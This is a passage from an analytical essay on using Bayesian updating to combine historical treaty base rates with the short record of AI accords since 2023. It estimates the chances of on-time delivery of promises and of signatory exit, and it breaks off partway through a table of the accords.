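# Updating historical treaty base rates on the short record of AI accords

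## The forecasting problem and the arithmetic of updating

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. To estimate the chance that a new arms control agreement will survive five years, a forecaster can count how many earlier ones did. For agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), the comparable cases are few and recent. States have signed about 14 AI accords since 2023, nearly all of them not legally binding. Here, "accord" means any written undertaking between states, binding or not, and "treaty" means a binding one.

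The record of older treaties is much longer than that of AI accords. The arms control database of the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, for instance, holds 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021. But those agreements concern missiles, mines and chemical weapons, and most date from a time when governments and diplomatic habits were different. Bayesian updating lets a forecaster combine this long record of somewhat different cases with the short record of AI accords. It starts with an estimate based on the older cases and adjusts it by a definite amount for each new result.

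### Two questions and four outcomes

Two questions make the task concrete.

**Question A:** Will a dated, checkable promise in a new AI accord be delivered on time?

**Question B:** Will a given signatory exit the accord within five years?

A promise to publish a scientific report by a stated month fits Question A because an outsider can check on the due date whether the report was published. A pledge to "deepen cooperation on safety" falls outside the question, even if the signatories do cooperate more, because it has no date and no criterion for whether it was met.

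The questions also differ in their unit, which is the promise in Question A and one state's membership of one accord in Question B. Suppose that an accord has 30 signatories and that each has a 1% chance of leaving within five years, independently of the others. The chance that at least one leaves is then 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Both figures are "exit rates", so mistaking the second for the first would overstate each state's chance of leaving by a factor of about 26.

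Four outcomes need separate records. Delivery means the signatories met a checkable promise by its date. Exit means a state withdrew from an accord or publicly disowned it. Lapse means the accord itself ended or its members stopped maintaining it. Effect means the accord produced the change in the world it was meant to produce.

A single treaty can do very well on one of these and badly on another. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and gave both sides until 1 June 1991 to destroy the ones they had. NATO (2019) reports that they destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American, and finished on 11 May, three weeks early. The treaty was therefore a complete success on delivery. Exit came in 2019. Washington had first complained to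 Moscow about a new Russian cruise missile in 2013 and announced in October 2018 that it would leave, and it completed its withdrawal on 2 August 2019. Because the treaty was between two powers, it lapsed the same day, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) records. The treaty had a large effect, removing a whole class of missile from Europe, but the effect did not outlast it. *How the INF Treaty died*, a collection of posts from the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk, covers events from Russian complaints in 2007 to the presence of Oreshnik, a new Russian intermediate-range missile, in Belarus.

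A forecaster who recorded the INF Treaty as a "success" in 1991 and then cited it as evidence that signatories stay would have been using a delivery rate to answer a question about exit. Neither side left within five years of signing, so the treaty counts as two cases of staying for Question B, even though an exit later ended it. The breach NATO accused Russia of falls under neither delivery nor exit, because the ban on new missiles had no due date and Moscow denied the charge while remaining a member.

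A country's exit from a treaty and the treaty's lapse can happen separately. The United States disowned the Arms Trade Treaty, a 2013 agreement on weapons sales, which remains in force without it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor ready.

The delivery rate of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission targets for 38 industrialised countries, depends on which countries are counted and what counts as compliance. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, checked the final emissions data for the first target period, 2008 to 2012. All 36 countries that took full part complied, a rate of 100%. Nine of them had emitted more than they promised and complied only by using the protocol's flexibility mechanisms, chiefly the purchase of carbon units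 from abroad, so the share that met the target at home was 27 in 36, or 75%. The United States stayed out and Canada dropped out. If they count as failures, the rate is 36 in 38, or 95%. Each figure is correct, but a base rate that mixes these measures across treaties has no clear meaning. For Question A, the natural choice is the test set out in the accord's own text, with departed members kept in the denominator, because a forecaster looking at a new accord does not yet know who will leave.

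Effect is by far the hardest of the four outcomes to score, which is one reason why Questions A and B leave it out. Under Kyoto, the member countries together beat their targets by an average of 2.4 billion tonnes of CO₂ equivalent a year. Shishlov and colleagues attribute 2.2 billion of that to "hot air", the surplus of allowances that former communist countries held because their industry had shrunk since the baseline year. Much of the apparent success thus came from an economic collapse that had happened before anyone signed. Patt, Rajamani and colleagues (2022), in *International cooperation*, their chapter of the UN climate panel's report, nonetheless find that the protocol led to "measurable and substantial avoided emissions". The course notes in Harvard's *Kyoto protocol and Paris agreement* call it a failure because global emissions rose 44% between 1997 and 2012. The verdicts differ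 because Patt and colleagues compare emissions with what they would have been without the protocol, while the Harvard notes compare them with the 1997 level.

It is also unclear whether Kyoto has lapsed. According to the environmental group AirClim (2025), the protocol still exists and its Adaptation Fund still operates, but countries made no new commitments under it for the years after 2020. Coders will record it as "in force" if they look at the legal instrument, but as "lapsed" if they look for current targets. Either rule is defensible if the forecaster fixes it in advance and applies it to both the old accords and the new ones.

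### Binding and non-binding accords

Most of the older evidence comes from treaties, but most AI accords are declarations. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) classes the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and the Seoul Declaration of 2024, both from international AI summits, as non-binding and closer to signals than to institutions.

The intention of the states involved separates binding agreements from non-binding ones. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that works on codifying international law, is drafting conclusions on how to tell them apart. In June 2026 the chair of its drafting committee presented the latest wording in *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026). The draft defines a non-binding agreement as a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such does not create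 any rights or obligations" under international law. A clause declaring the agreement non-binding is "normally sufficient" to settle the matter, although other provisions can contradict it. Without such a clause, lawyers weigh all the signs of intention together. The title alone does not decide the matter, so a "memorandum of understanding" may or may not be binding.

Binding and non-binding agreements differ less in practice than their legal status suggests. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), who assembled more than three thousand non-binding US agreements in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, explain that breaking one does not trigger the international rules on state responsibility, under which an injured state can demand redress. But international law has little central enforcement and relies heavily on reciprocity, reputation and coordination, which also work on non-binding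 promises. In *Nonbinding International Agreements*, Hathaway lists what binding form adds, including a duty to perform, greater reputational damage, reciprocal penalties and sometimes access to domestic courts. The treaty record is therefore relevant to AI declarations, at least for forecasting whether states will keep their promises, though the legal analysis does not establish how relevant it is.

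Treaties and political commitments differ most in how a state can leave them. To leave a treaty, a state must follow the treaty's own terms or obtain the consent of all the other parties. If the treaty has no exit clause but implies a right to leave, the state must give 12 months' notice. A state can abandon a political commitment at any time without breaking international law, according to the Congressional Research Service's May 2018 report *Withdrawal from International Agreements*, although other governments may retaliate politically. The report compares two cases. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change, but the agreement's terms delayed the withdrawal until November 2020. The Obama administration had treated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment, so on that view no waiting period applied when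 Trump withdrew in May 2018. Some observers disputed that view, arguing that a UN Security Council resolution had made parts of the deal binding.

When a state has no legal duty to give notice, the workable test of exit is a public act, either an announcement of withdrawal or a government statement that it no longer supports the accord. In April 2019 Trump told the annual meeting of the National Rifle Association that the United States would withdraw from the Arms Trade Treaty. Washington had signed the treaty but never ratified it, so there was little to withdraw from in law, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe the step as "unsigning". It still counts as an exit. Missing a deadline does not, because that is a failure of delivery, and neither does declining to sign the next declaration in a series. The date of exit is the date of the first public disavowal, because non-binding accords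 offer no other date.

This definition misses governments that quietly lose interest in a declaration. They have no reason to say so, and if they stop sending officials to meetings, nobody will record an exit. Non-binding accords are easier to leave than treaties, which should make exits more common, but governments can also easily stay in them in name only, which should make recorded exits rarer. The legal form doesn't show which effect is stronger, so a low exit count among AI declarations is weak evidence that governments are still committed to them.

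### Updating a rate by hand

Suppose that states deliver dated promises of a certain kind on time at some underlying rate, θ (theta). Forecasters can observe only the results, and a handful of results is consistent with many values of θ. If three promises out of five arrive on time, the obvious estimate is 60%. A true rate of 60% would produce exactly three out of five about 35% of the time, but a rate of 40% would do so about 23% of the time and a rate of 80% about 20% of the time, so five cases provide little basis for distinguishing among these rates.

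Bayesian statistics deals with this by giving θ a probability distribution. The distribution that the forecaster holds before counting the new results is the prior, and the one that results from the count is the posterior. For a rate between 0 and 1 the usual choice of prior is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and a density proportional to

θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1).

A Beta(a,b) distribution has a mean of a/(a+b). Beta(1,1) is flat, making every rate equally plausible. Beta(7,3) has a mean of 70% and most of its weight above one half.

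The beta distribution is useful because it is easy to update. If y promises out of n succeed, the probability of that result is proportional to θ^y × (1−θ)^(n−y). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this quantity, which adds the exponents, so the posterior is another beta distribution, Beta(a+y, b+n−y). The forecaster only has to add the successes to a and the failures to b.

The parameters behave like a tally of earlier cases, a successes and b failures. Their sum is the prior size, m: the number of observed accords that the prior is worth. (A tutorial on R-universe, a site for software in the statistical language R, uses the name "prior sample size".) The mean of the posterior is

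(a + y) / (m + n),

which one can rearrange as a weighted average:

posterior mean = (1 − w) × prior mean + w × observed rate, where w = n/(n + m).

The weight w on the new data depends only on how many new cases there are and how many old cases the prior is worth. The posterior mean is also the probability that the next promise of the same kind will succeed, so it is the answer to Question A.

A prior mean of 70% with m = 10 corresponds to Beta(7,3). If five promises then fall due and states deliver three, the posterior is Beta(7+3, 3+2), or Beta(10,5), with a mean of 10/15, about 67%. The weighted average gives the same figure, since w is 5/15, or one third, and two thirds of 70% plus one third of 60% is about 67%. The uncertainty shrinks only a little, with the central 95% of the distribution narrowing from 40–93% to 42–87%.

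With m = 10, the estimate would have dropped from 70% to 7/15, or 47%, if all five promises had failed, and risen to 80% if all five had succeeded. With m = 100 and the same prior mean, five failures would have lowered it only to 67%, and three successes in five would have lowered it to 69.5%. With m = 2, three successes in five would have lowered it to 63%. The same results move the estimate by different amounts only because the forecaster's trust in the starting rate, represented by m, differs.

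Enough data will eventually outweigh a confident prior. *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, a chapter of the textbook *Bayes Rules!*, gives an example about the share of films that pass a simple test of how they portray women. Two analysts share a prior of Beta(14,1), whose mean is 93%. The first watches 13 films and the second watches 99, and about 46% pass in each sample. The first analyst's estimate falls to 71% and the second's to 53%, because the data get 46% of the weight in the small sample and 87% in the large one. The record of AI accords is short, so their forecasters are in the first analyst's position and will be for years.

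### Fourteen accords against 128

If a forecaster pools the 14 AI accords with the 128 older agreements, then n = 14, m = 128, and w = 14/142, just under 10%. About 90% of the estimate then comes from the older agreements, whatever happens to the AI accords. If the forecaster instead decides that the older agreements have no bearing on AI, then m = 0, w = 100%, and the estimate rests only on the 14 AI accords.

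The weight given to the older record matters whenever the two records differ. If, for illustration, the older agreements delivered 70% of the time and seven of the 14 AI accords did, merging the records would give 68%, while ignoring the older one would give 50%.

*Power Priors Based on Multiple Historical Studies for Binary Outcomes* (Gravestock and Held, 2018) addresses this problem, which is familiar in medical statistics, for antibiotic trials in which patients are hard to recruit and the earlier trials vary. The paper describes treating all the historical trials as one large trial, discounted by a single factor, as "a rather strong assumption". It sets out two broad ways of using old data without simply merging it with the new. The "equal but discounted" approach assumes that old and new cases share a single rate but counts each old case as only a fraction of a new one. The "exchangeable"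 approach gives each study its own rate and assumes that all those rates come from a common distribution, so the influence of the old data depends on how widely rates vary between groups (the between-class variation, τ).

Discounting is the easier of the two to see in numbers. The table uses the same imaginary rates, 70% and 50%.

| Worth of one older agreement, in AI accords | Prior size m | Weight on the AI record | Estimate |
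|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 10% | 68% |
| 1/2 | 64 | 18% | 66% |
| 1/4 | 32 | 30% | 64% |
| about 1/9 | 14 | 50% | 60% |
| 1/20 | 6.4 | 69% | 56% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 50% |

Halving the weight given to each older agreement moves the forecast by less than two points. The AI record carries as much weight as the old record only when nine older agreements count for about as much as one AI accord.

Which row is right depends on several judgements, some of which change n rather than m. The 14 signatures overstate the number of results, because some promises have not fallen due. For Question B, no accord signed since 2023 has yet been through a full five years, so a strict count of completed cases would be zero. The same governments also sign one accord after another, and a single change of administration could cause several to fail at once, so there are fewer independent cases than accords on the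 list. Both considerations reduce the weight on the AI record.

Using the old record also requires judging which agreements belong in the reference class, whether the people who coded them scored the outcome now in question, and whether any known difference between AI accords and the rest gives reason to expect a different rate. The 128 agreements also differ from one another. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, found that nearly 40% of them have no oversight of any kind, while others provide for independent inspectors. The more such differences matter, the smaller m should be, and the more weight the AI record receives. If only five of the 14 AI accords have yielded usable results, that weight is under 4% when each older agreement counts in full, and one third when the whole older record counts as ten accords.

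## Getting a starting rate from past treaties and summit pledges

No dataset answers Question A or Question B directly. Researchers have counted withdrawals from treaties on the United Nations register, measured how long American agreements last, and scored how well G7 and G20 governments keep their summit promises. Each measure has its own unit and definition of failure, so a forecaster has to convert it before using it as the mean of a prior. Some conversions change the figure severalfold.

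### Exits from UN-registered treaties

The largest count of exits is in Schmidt's *Damaged Relations*, a study of how other countries treat a state that has left a treaty. Schmidt used the United Nations Treaty Series, the UN's public register, to collect ratifications and withdrawals for multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010. States ratified 2,579 such treaties a total of 74,255 times and withdrew 1,430 times. Schmidt classes 572 of the withdrawals as unilateral, meaning one state left while the others remained bound. The rest were cooperative, as when the members of the Warsaw Pact dissolved it together in 1991, or when states left the trade agreement GATT for the World Trade Organization, which replaced it.

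Dividing 572 unilateral exits by 74,255 ratifications gives 0.77%, or about one exit per 130 ratifications. This is not a yearly rate, because it combines ratifications tracked for very different lengths of time. A state that ratified a treaty in 1946 had 64 years in which to leave before the data end, while a state that ratified one in 2009 had a single year.

The overall exit rate of 0.77% sets a rough ceiling for Question B, since the share of ratifications that ended in exit within five years should be lower. States that joined after 2005 had less than five years to leave, but correcting for them would not change the figure much. If exits were spread evenly over an average membership of, say, 25 years, a fifth of them would fall in the first five years, and the five-year rate would be about 0.15%.

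The 0.77% figure is a rate per ratification, not per treaty. The 572 exits came from 222 treaties, so 8.6% of treaties lost at least one member this way. The average treaty had about 29 ratifications. If each ratification had carried an independent 0.77% chance of ending in exit, about 20% of treaties of that size would have lost a member. The actual share is less than half that, partly because treaties vary in size and partly because exits cluster within treaties. Treaties that lost any members lost 2.6 on average. Schmidt cites earlier research showing that one departure makes others more likely, and therefore analyses only the first exit from each treaty.

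The earlier estimate of a 26% chance that an accord with 30 signatories loses at least one assumed that they decide independently. If they tend to leave in groups, the chance of losing any is lower than 26%, but the chance of losing several is higher than it would be if they decided independently.

Exit rates also vary by subject. Dividing Schmidt's first exits by the number of treaties in each field gives 4% for security (9 of 244), 9% for the environment (39 of 454), 12% for economics (121 of 1,049) and 19% for human rights (77 of 396). Some treaties belong to more than one field. A forecaster who used security treaties as the reference class would therefore start from less than half the average rate, but that estimate is based on only nine exits.

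The register has gaps that matter for AI. It contains only exits that a state formally reported, so it omits governments that stopped complying without sending a notice. In all but two of the 222 first exits, the state gave notice as the treaty required, and Schmidt suspects that departures that follow the rules are more likely to be recorded than flagrant ones. Schmidt also excludes informal agreements, which include most AI accords, arguing that outsiders cannot clearly observe who enters and leaves them.

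The data also stop in 2010, before the United States withdrew from the Paris Agreement, the INF Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights. The Nation (2026) discusses later American departures from an Asian agreement against piracy, the International Lead and Zinc Study Group and the International Cotton Advisory Committee. A withdrawal rate based on 1945–2010 is probably too low for the United States today, and may be too low for other countries if American departures encourage them to leave treaties too.

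Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that withdrawals from international organisations generally do not end the organisation, although the departure of a founding member can hasten its end. When an economically powerful state leaves, the organisation even seems more likely to survive, often because it reforms or the state comes back. The rate at which accords lapse therefore needs to be estimated separately from the rate at which members leave.

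### How long agreements last

The best evidence on how often treaties lapse comes from the United States. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* tracks 7,966 agreements that the country concluded between 1982 and 2012, and counts an agreement as ended when it drops off the State Department's annual list of agreements in force. About 20% ended during the study, after an average of 7.3 years. Dividing those endings by the dataset's 129,518 entries, one per agreement per year, gives an average rate of roughly 1.2% a year.

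Nyarko asked whether an agreement's form under American law affects how long it lasts. The US Constitution requires two thirds of the Senate to consent to what American lawyers call a treaty. Presidents can conclude an "executive agreement" without that consent, usually under a law that Congress has already passed. International law treats both as equally binding. Only 5% of the agreements in the study were Senate treaties.

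Nyarko compared executive agreements with Senate treaties by estimating how likely a "typical" agreement was to break down over about 30 years. Setting each characteristic to its average or most common value gives a defence agreement with Mexico signed under President Reagan. Nyarko estimates that this agreement had a 50% chance of breaking down by 2012 as an executive agreement and a 15% chance as a Senate treaty.

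The 50% is too high. Both figures match the cumulative hazard, which is a running total of the risk at each moment. That total can exceed 1, so it is not a probability. If it is H, the chance that an agreement has ended is

1 − e^(−H).

This gives 39% for executive agreements (H = 0.5) and 14% for Senate treaties (H = 0.15). Nyarko's survival curves, which plot the share of agreements still in force, match these results, so the starting rates to use are about 40% and 14%. At any given age, a Senate treaty's risk was about 30% of an executive agreement's.

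Nyarko attributes the gap mainly to signalling. Winning over two thirds of the Senate takes time and political favours, so a president who does it shows that the promise matters. The gap was slightly wider for agreements signed when the president had weak support in the Senate, which fits this explanation, though Nyarko calls that evidence preliminary. If the explanation is right, an agreement's form partly reflects how serious the government was to begin with. A non-binding declaration takes even less effort than an executive agreement, which is some reason to expect AI declarations to lapse sooner than treaties or executive agreements. But Nyarko's data contain no non-binding accords, so this is an extrapolation.

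A long life is also weak evidence that an agreement is strong. Nyarko measures duration because compliance is hard to define and harder to compare, since no common scale exists for breaches of a tax treaty and of a nuclear one. But an agreement can survive for decades because it requires so little that nobody has a reason to end it, and a successful one can end on schedule. START I, an American-Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, expired at the end of its term in December 2009, and Nyarko's method counts that the same as any other ending. The problem is worse for declarations, because most have no expiry date and remain formally in place until someone revokes them.

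Arms control is an obvious place to look for a lapse rate from a field closer to AI. Wan and colleagues, who studied the Uppsala database at a two-day research event, sort its 128 agreements by oversight but do not give a lapse rate. Nearly 40% of the agreements, the largest group, have no oversight. Others provide only for consultation, have states report on themselves, or use independent inspectors.

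Wan and colleagues also describe a "Great Expiry" of verified agreements. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, one of which was New START. This is mostly a decline in new agreements rather than a lapse of existing ones. The counts would be the same whether all 17 agreements from the 1990s were still in force or none were. Calculating a lapse rate would require a start date and an end date for each of the 128 agreements.

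The figures on oversight are more useful as a warning that compliance can be hard to judge. Without inspections, an agreement may have no recorded violations because every state complied or because violations went undetected.

### Scores for summit pledges

The closest historical record for Question A comes from the G7 and the G20, two groups of large economies whose leaders make non-binding promises at a summit each year. Research groups at the University of Toronto have published compliance reports on the G7 since 1996 and covered the G20 since its first leaders' summit in 2008.

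The method is the same for both. Analysts list every commitment in the summit's documents and select a few for scoring. They then look for public evidence of what each member did before the next summit. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to act or acting against the pledge. The groups convert the average score, S, into a percentage with the formula

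P = 50 × (S + 1).

The formula counts partial compliance as 50%, so if every country only partly kept every promise, the published score would be 50% even though no country had fully kept any promise. Question A has a yes-or-no answer, so the better measure is the share of scores that are +1, meaning full compliance.

Counting only full compliance gives a lower rate than the average compliance score at each of three recent summits. *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gives an average of 85%, but only 132 of its 180 scores (73%) are +1, meaning full compliance. For the next G20 summit, in Rio de Janeiro, *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) gives an average of 70%, with full compliance in half of the cases. For the G7's 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van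 Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives an average of 80%, with full compliance in 66% of cases.

| Summit | Pledges scored | Published average | Scores of +1 | Pledges that every member fully kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 New Delhi, 2023 | 9 of 290 | 85% | 132 of 180 (73%) | 1 |
| G20 Rio de Janeiro, 2024 | 13 of 174 | 70% | 135 of 272 (50%) | 0 |
| G7 Kananaskis, 2025 | 20 of 148 | 80% | 106 of 160 (66%) | 4 |

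Together, the three reports show full compliance in 373 of 612 cases, or 61%. The longer record is similar. Rapson and Kirton (2024), in *AI for Global Governance*, put full compliance at 62% for the G7 and 54% for the G20. Their dataset holds 5,994 G7 assessments and 7,940 G20 assessments.

The last column of the table counts a pledge as delivered only when every member has fully kept it. By that standard, the delivery rate over these three summits is 5 in 42, or 12%. This would suit a promise that each signatory must carry out separately, such as passing a law. But many promises in AI accords need only one actor, such as a secretariat that has to publish a report. For those, the individual member's score of 61% is a better guide.

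These rates also rest on a selected sample. The analysts choose pledges that are important, measurable and possible to act on within a year. Many only ask governments to "support" or "promote" something, and few name a product and a date. At Kananaskis the leaders promised to develop a roadmap for markets in critical minerals, the metals used in batteries and electronics. An outsider can easily check whether such a document exists. That pledge had the lowest score of the 20, 31%, and none of the eight members complied in full. The leaders also asked their ministers to deliver a work plan on AI and energy before the end of the year. *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton 2025) records that the ministers produced it at a meeting in Toronto on 30–31 October 2025. Question A is about exactly this kind of promise, but the analysts did not include it among the 20 they scored.

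Rapson and Kirton offer more systematic evidence on dates. In their regression on G20 scores from 2008 to 2021, a pledge that mentioned a date was 40% less likely to succeed. This percentage must refer to odds rather than probability, because some of their other effects exceed 100% and a 54% probability cannot more than double. A 54% chance is equivalent to odds of 1.17 to 1. Cutting those odds by 40% gives 0.70 to 1, or a 41% chance.

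Part of this penalty may come from the timing of the scoring. Analysts score a pledge about a year after the summit, when a target for 2030 will usually still be "work in progress". Pledges with a multi-year timeframe had 37% lower odds. The penalty may be smaller for promises that fall due within the scoring period, which are the kind Question A covers.

The odds of compliance were 55% higher when ministers had met before the summit and 19% higher for pledges on digital subjects. If the effects multiply, a dated digital pledge that followed a ministerial meeting would have a 57% chance of compliance, close to the average. These adjustments deserve little weight, because the factors Rapson and Kirton measured together explain only 8.3% of the variation in G20 compliance.

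### The AI pledges

In New Delhi in September 2023, G20 leaders promised to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". A compliance report gave all 20 members the full score on this pledge. The other eight pledges in the report averaged 83%, and the lowest score was 70%, for the pledge on the gender pay gap. The AI pledge was the only one of the nine that Russia fully complied with.

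The score of 100% mostly reflects an undemanding pledge and lenient scoring rules. A member needed to take one action that promoted cooperation and one that furthered discussion of governance, and a single action could count as both. Raina and Batra accept verbal affirmation as an action and do not require a new initiative. The evidence for Argentina includes a seminar on web accessibility and AI, a regional conference, and a UN General Assembly resolution of March 2024. The Assembly adopted that resolution by consensus, so it does little to distinguish countries that kept the pledge from those that did not.

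G7 pledges on AI have also scored well. Kirton reports average compliance of 92% since 2018, against 78% for all subjects over the whole history of the G7, and concludes that "what G7 leaders promise together at their summits, their governments then do back home". The 92% averages the scores of only four pledges (75%, 100%, 94% and 100%), out of 57 on AI that the leaders made between 2018 and 2024. One of the four, from 2019, was to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI". Two more pledges, made at Kananaskis, on AI for small businesses and for energy supply, scored 88% each, with six of the eight members complying in full.

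A forecaster should leave AI pledges made since 2023 out of the starting rate. Otherwise their good results would count twice, once in the starting rate and again in the AI record. Removing the AI pledge from the New Delhi figures lowers full compliance from 73% to 70%, and removing the two from Kananaskis lowers it from 66% to 65%. None of the 13 pledges scored for Rio was about AI.

The Rio report shows how fast a government's record can change. The United States scored 94% on the New Delhi pledges and 27% on the Rio ones, the lowest of any member. Donald Trump had returned to the presidency in between. An average over many years smooths out such swings, but a forecast for a single new accord has to account for which governments will be in office when its promises fall due.

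### High compliance and small effects

Most of these records look encouraging. Few states leave treaties, most Senate treaties last for decades, and governments fully keep more than half of their summit pledges. Political scientists have argued since the 1990s about what such records mean.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue in *On Compliance* (1993) that states mostly comply with the treaties they join, and that when they fall short, the cause is usually vague wording, a lack of capacity or a need for more time rather than deliberate cheating. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states mostly sign agreements that require what they would have done anyway. High compliance is then little evidence that an agreement changed anything. An agreement that demanded real change would meet more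 resistance and need enforcement to hold.

The summit scores give Downs and colleagues some support. The AI pledge that all 20 members kept required almost nothing of them, and G20 pledges that named a sum of money had 55% lower odds of success. A promise that truly constrains governments should be harder to keep, yet pledges in more binding language had 37% higher odds of success, which fits their argument less well. Leaders may save strong language for promises they already mean to carry out, which would again be selection.

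Schmidt's main result is that in the seven years after a state left a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with that state than comparable non-members did. If relations had already been worsening for other reasons, one would expect a drop before the exit too, but there was none. Schmidt takes this as evidence against the view that treaties are just a by-product of interests and power. The result shows that governments care when a partner leaves, but not that the treaty had changed how anyone behaved.

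The largest body of evidence on the effects of treaties comes from a review led by Steven Hoffman, a specialist in global health law. Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases and screened 24,096 records to find 224 studies that measured a treaty's impact. The team then combined the 82 higher-quality studies in a meta-analysis. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* reports that treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. Some may have done harm. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child probably led to a rise in child labour.

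The team looked for features that might make treaties work better in other fields, including security and the environment. Among the features negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms showed any potential. This agrees with what Downs and colleagues expected, and it is discouraging for AI declarations, which are neither trade agreements nor enforceable. But a meta-analysis of this kind estimates the size of effects and doesn't count how many treaties succeeded, so it supplies no base rate for effect.

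Countries can comply with an environmental treaty even when it has little effect on what they do. Kyoto's compliance rate was 95%, but most of its surplus was "hot air", meaning that emissions were below target for reasons other than the treaty. The usual example of an environmental treaty that did change behaviour is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It restricts trade in those chemicals with countries that haven't joined, a kind of enforcement that Kyoto largely lacked.

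For Questions A and B, selection is harmless as long as the next accord resembles the earlier ones. If governments mostly promise what they were going to do anyway, and keep making promises of that kind, the old delivery rate remains a good forecast of the new one. The old rate is misleading when a new accord requires more. A record of promises to "further discussions" is little help in forecasting whether a government will keep a promise to let foreign inspectors test an unreleased AI model by March. For a promise like that, the forecaster should start near the bottom of the range.

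### Starting rates for the two questions

For Question A, a reasonable starting rate is 60%, with a range of 40% to 75%. The long-run figures for full compliance are 54% and 62%, and the three latest reports together give 61%, or 59% without their AI pledges. The low end of the range is the chance for an average G20 pledge after the full penalty for naming a date. The high end is slightly above the result for New Delhi, the best of the three recent summits. The range excludes Kyoto's 95% because Kyoto's members had binding targets and could meet them by buying emissions credits, which signatories of an AI declaration cannot do.

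For Question B, the treaty data suggest a five-year exit rate between 0.15% and 0.77% per signatory. The rate for AI accords should probably be higher, since leaving a declaration takes no notice period and the treaty data miss the recent American withdrawals. No dataset measures how much higher, but a rough guide is Nyarko's finding that executive agreements ran about 3.3 times the risk of Senate treaties. If non-binding accords are weaker than treaties by the same factor, the upper figure rises from 0.77% to about 2.5%. A starting rate of 1% is between those two figures and is more a judgement than a measurement. It is an average over signatories, and the United States warrants a higher rate than most because it has disowned several accords in the past decade.

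| Question | Starting rate | Range | Basis of the low end | Basis of the high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a dated, checkable promise is delivered on time | 60% | 40–75% | G20 average, reduced for pledges that name a date | Full compliance with the New Delhi pledges |
| B: a given signatory exits within five years | 1% | 0.15–2.5% | UN treaty exits, spread evenly over 25 years | All UN treaty exits, multiplied by 3.3 for weaker legal form |

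## Counting what the AI accords have done since 2023

To update the starting rates of 60% for delivery and 1% for exit, a forecaster needs a list of AI accords and a fixed rule for what belongs on it. Without the rule, the forecaster will tend to remember the accords that made headlines, which are unlikely to be typical.

### Which texts belong on the list

An accord goes on the list if it meets three conditions. At least two national governments must have made it between January 2023 and 5 December 2026. AI must be its subject. The governments must have published it in writing, as a joint text or in matching announcements.

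Two American–Chinese deals qualify under the last condition although they have no joint document. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and each government published its own account. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel.

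A later deal between Trump and Xi is not on the list because it rests on one official's account of a conversation. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC after the leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026 that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation that uses AI. The deal would become a 15th accord if both governments put it in writing.

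The list also excludes UN resolutions. The General Assembly adopted resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025, but a state that votes for a resolution joins nothing it could later leave, so Question B cannot apply. The list also excludes the AI paragraphs in the yearly G7 and G20 communiqués. Most have no date, though including them would add at least one success, the G7's work plan on AI and energy. The Hiroshima Process also came out of the G7, but it qualifies because it has its own guiding principles and code of conduct.

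The list excludes pledges by companies. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, six countries and ten AI companies signed the Paris Call of November 2026, so the list includes the Call only for the six countries.

The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models is the least certain entry and is included provisionally. The French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites it among earlier steps towards cooperation but does not name its signatories. Dropping this entry would leave 13 accords and change none of the results.

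### The fourteen accords

REAIM stands for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea started. Ages are as of 5 December 2026. A dash means the count includes no dated promise from the accord's signatories.

| Accord | Date | Signatories | Legal form | Age in years | Dated promise and result | Exit or lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | 16 Feb 2023 | More than 50 states | Non-binding | 3.8 | – | None |
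| Hiroshima Process | 30 Oct 2023 | G7 states and the EU | Non-binding | 3.1 | Policy framework by end of 2023: delivered | None |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 Nov 2023 | 28 states and the EU | Non-binding | 3.1 | Meet again in 2024: delivered | None |
| Political Declaration on military AI, led by the US | Nov 2023 | 58 states | Non-binding | 3.1 | – | None |
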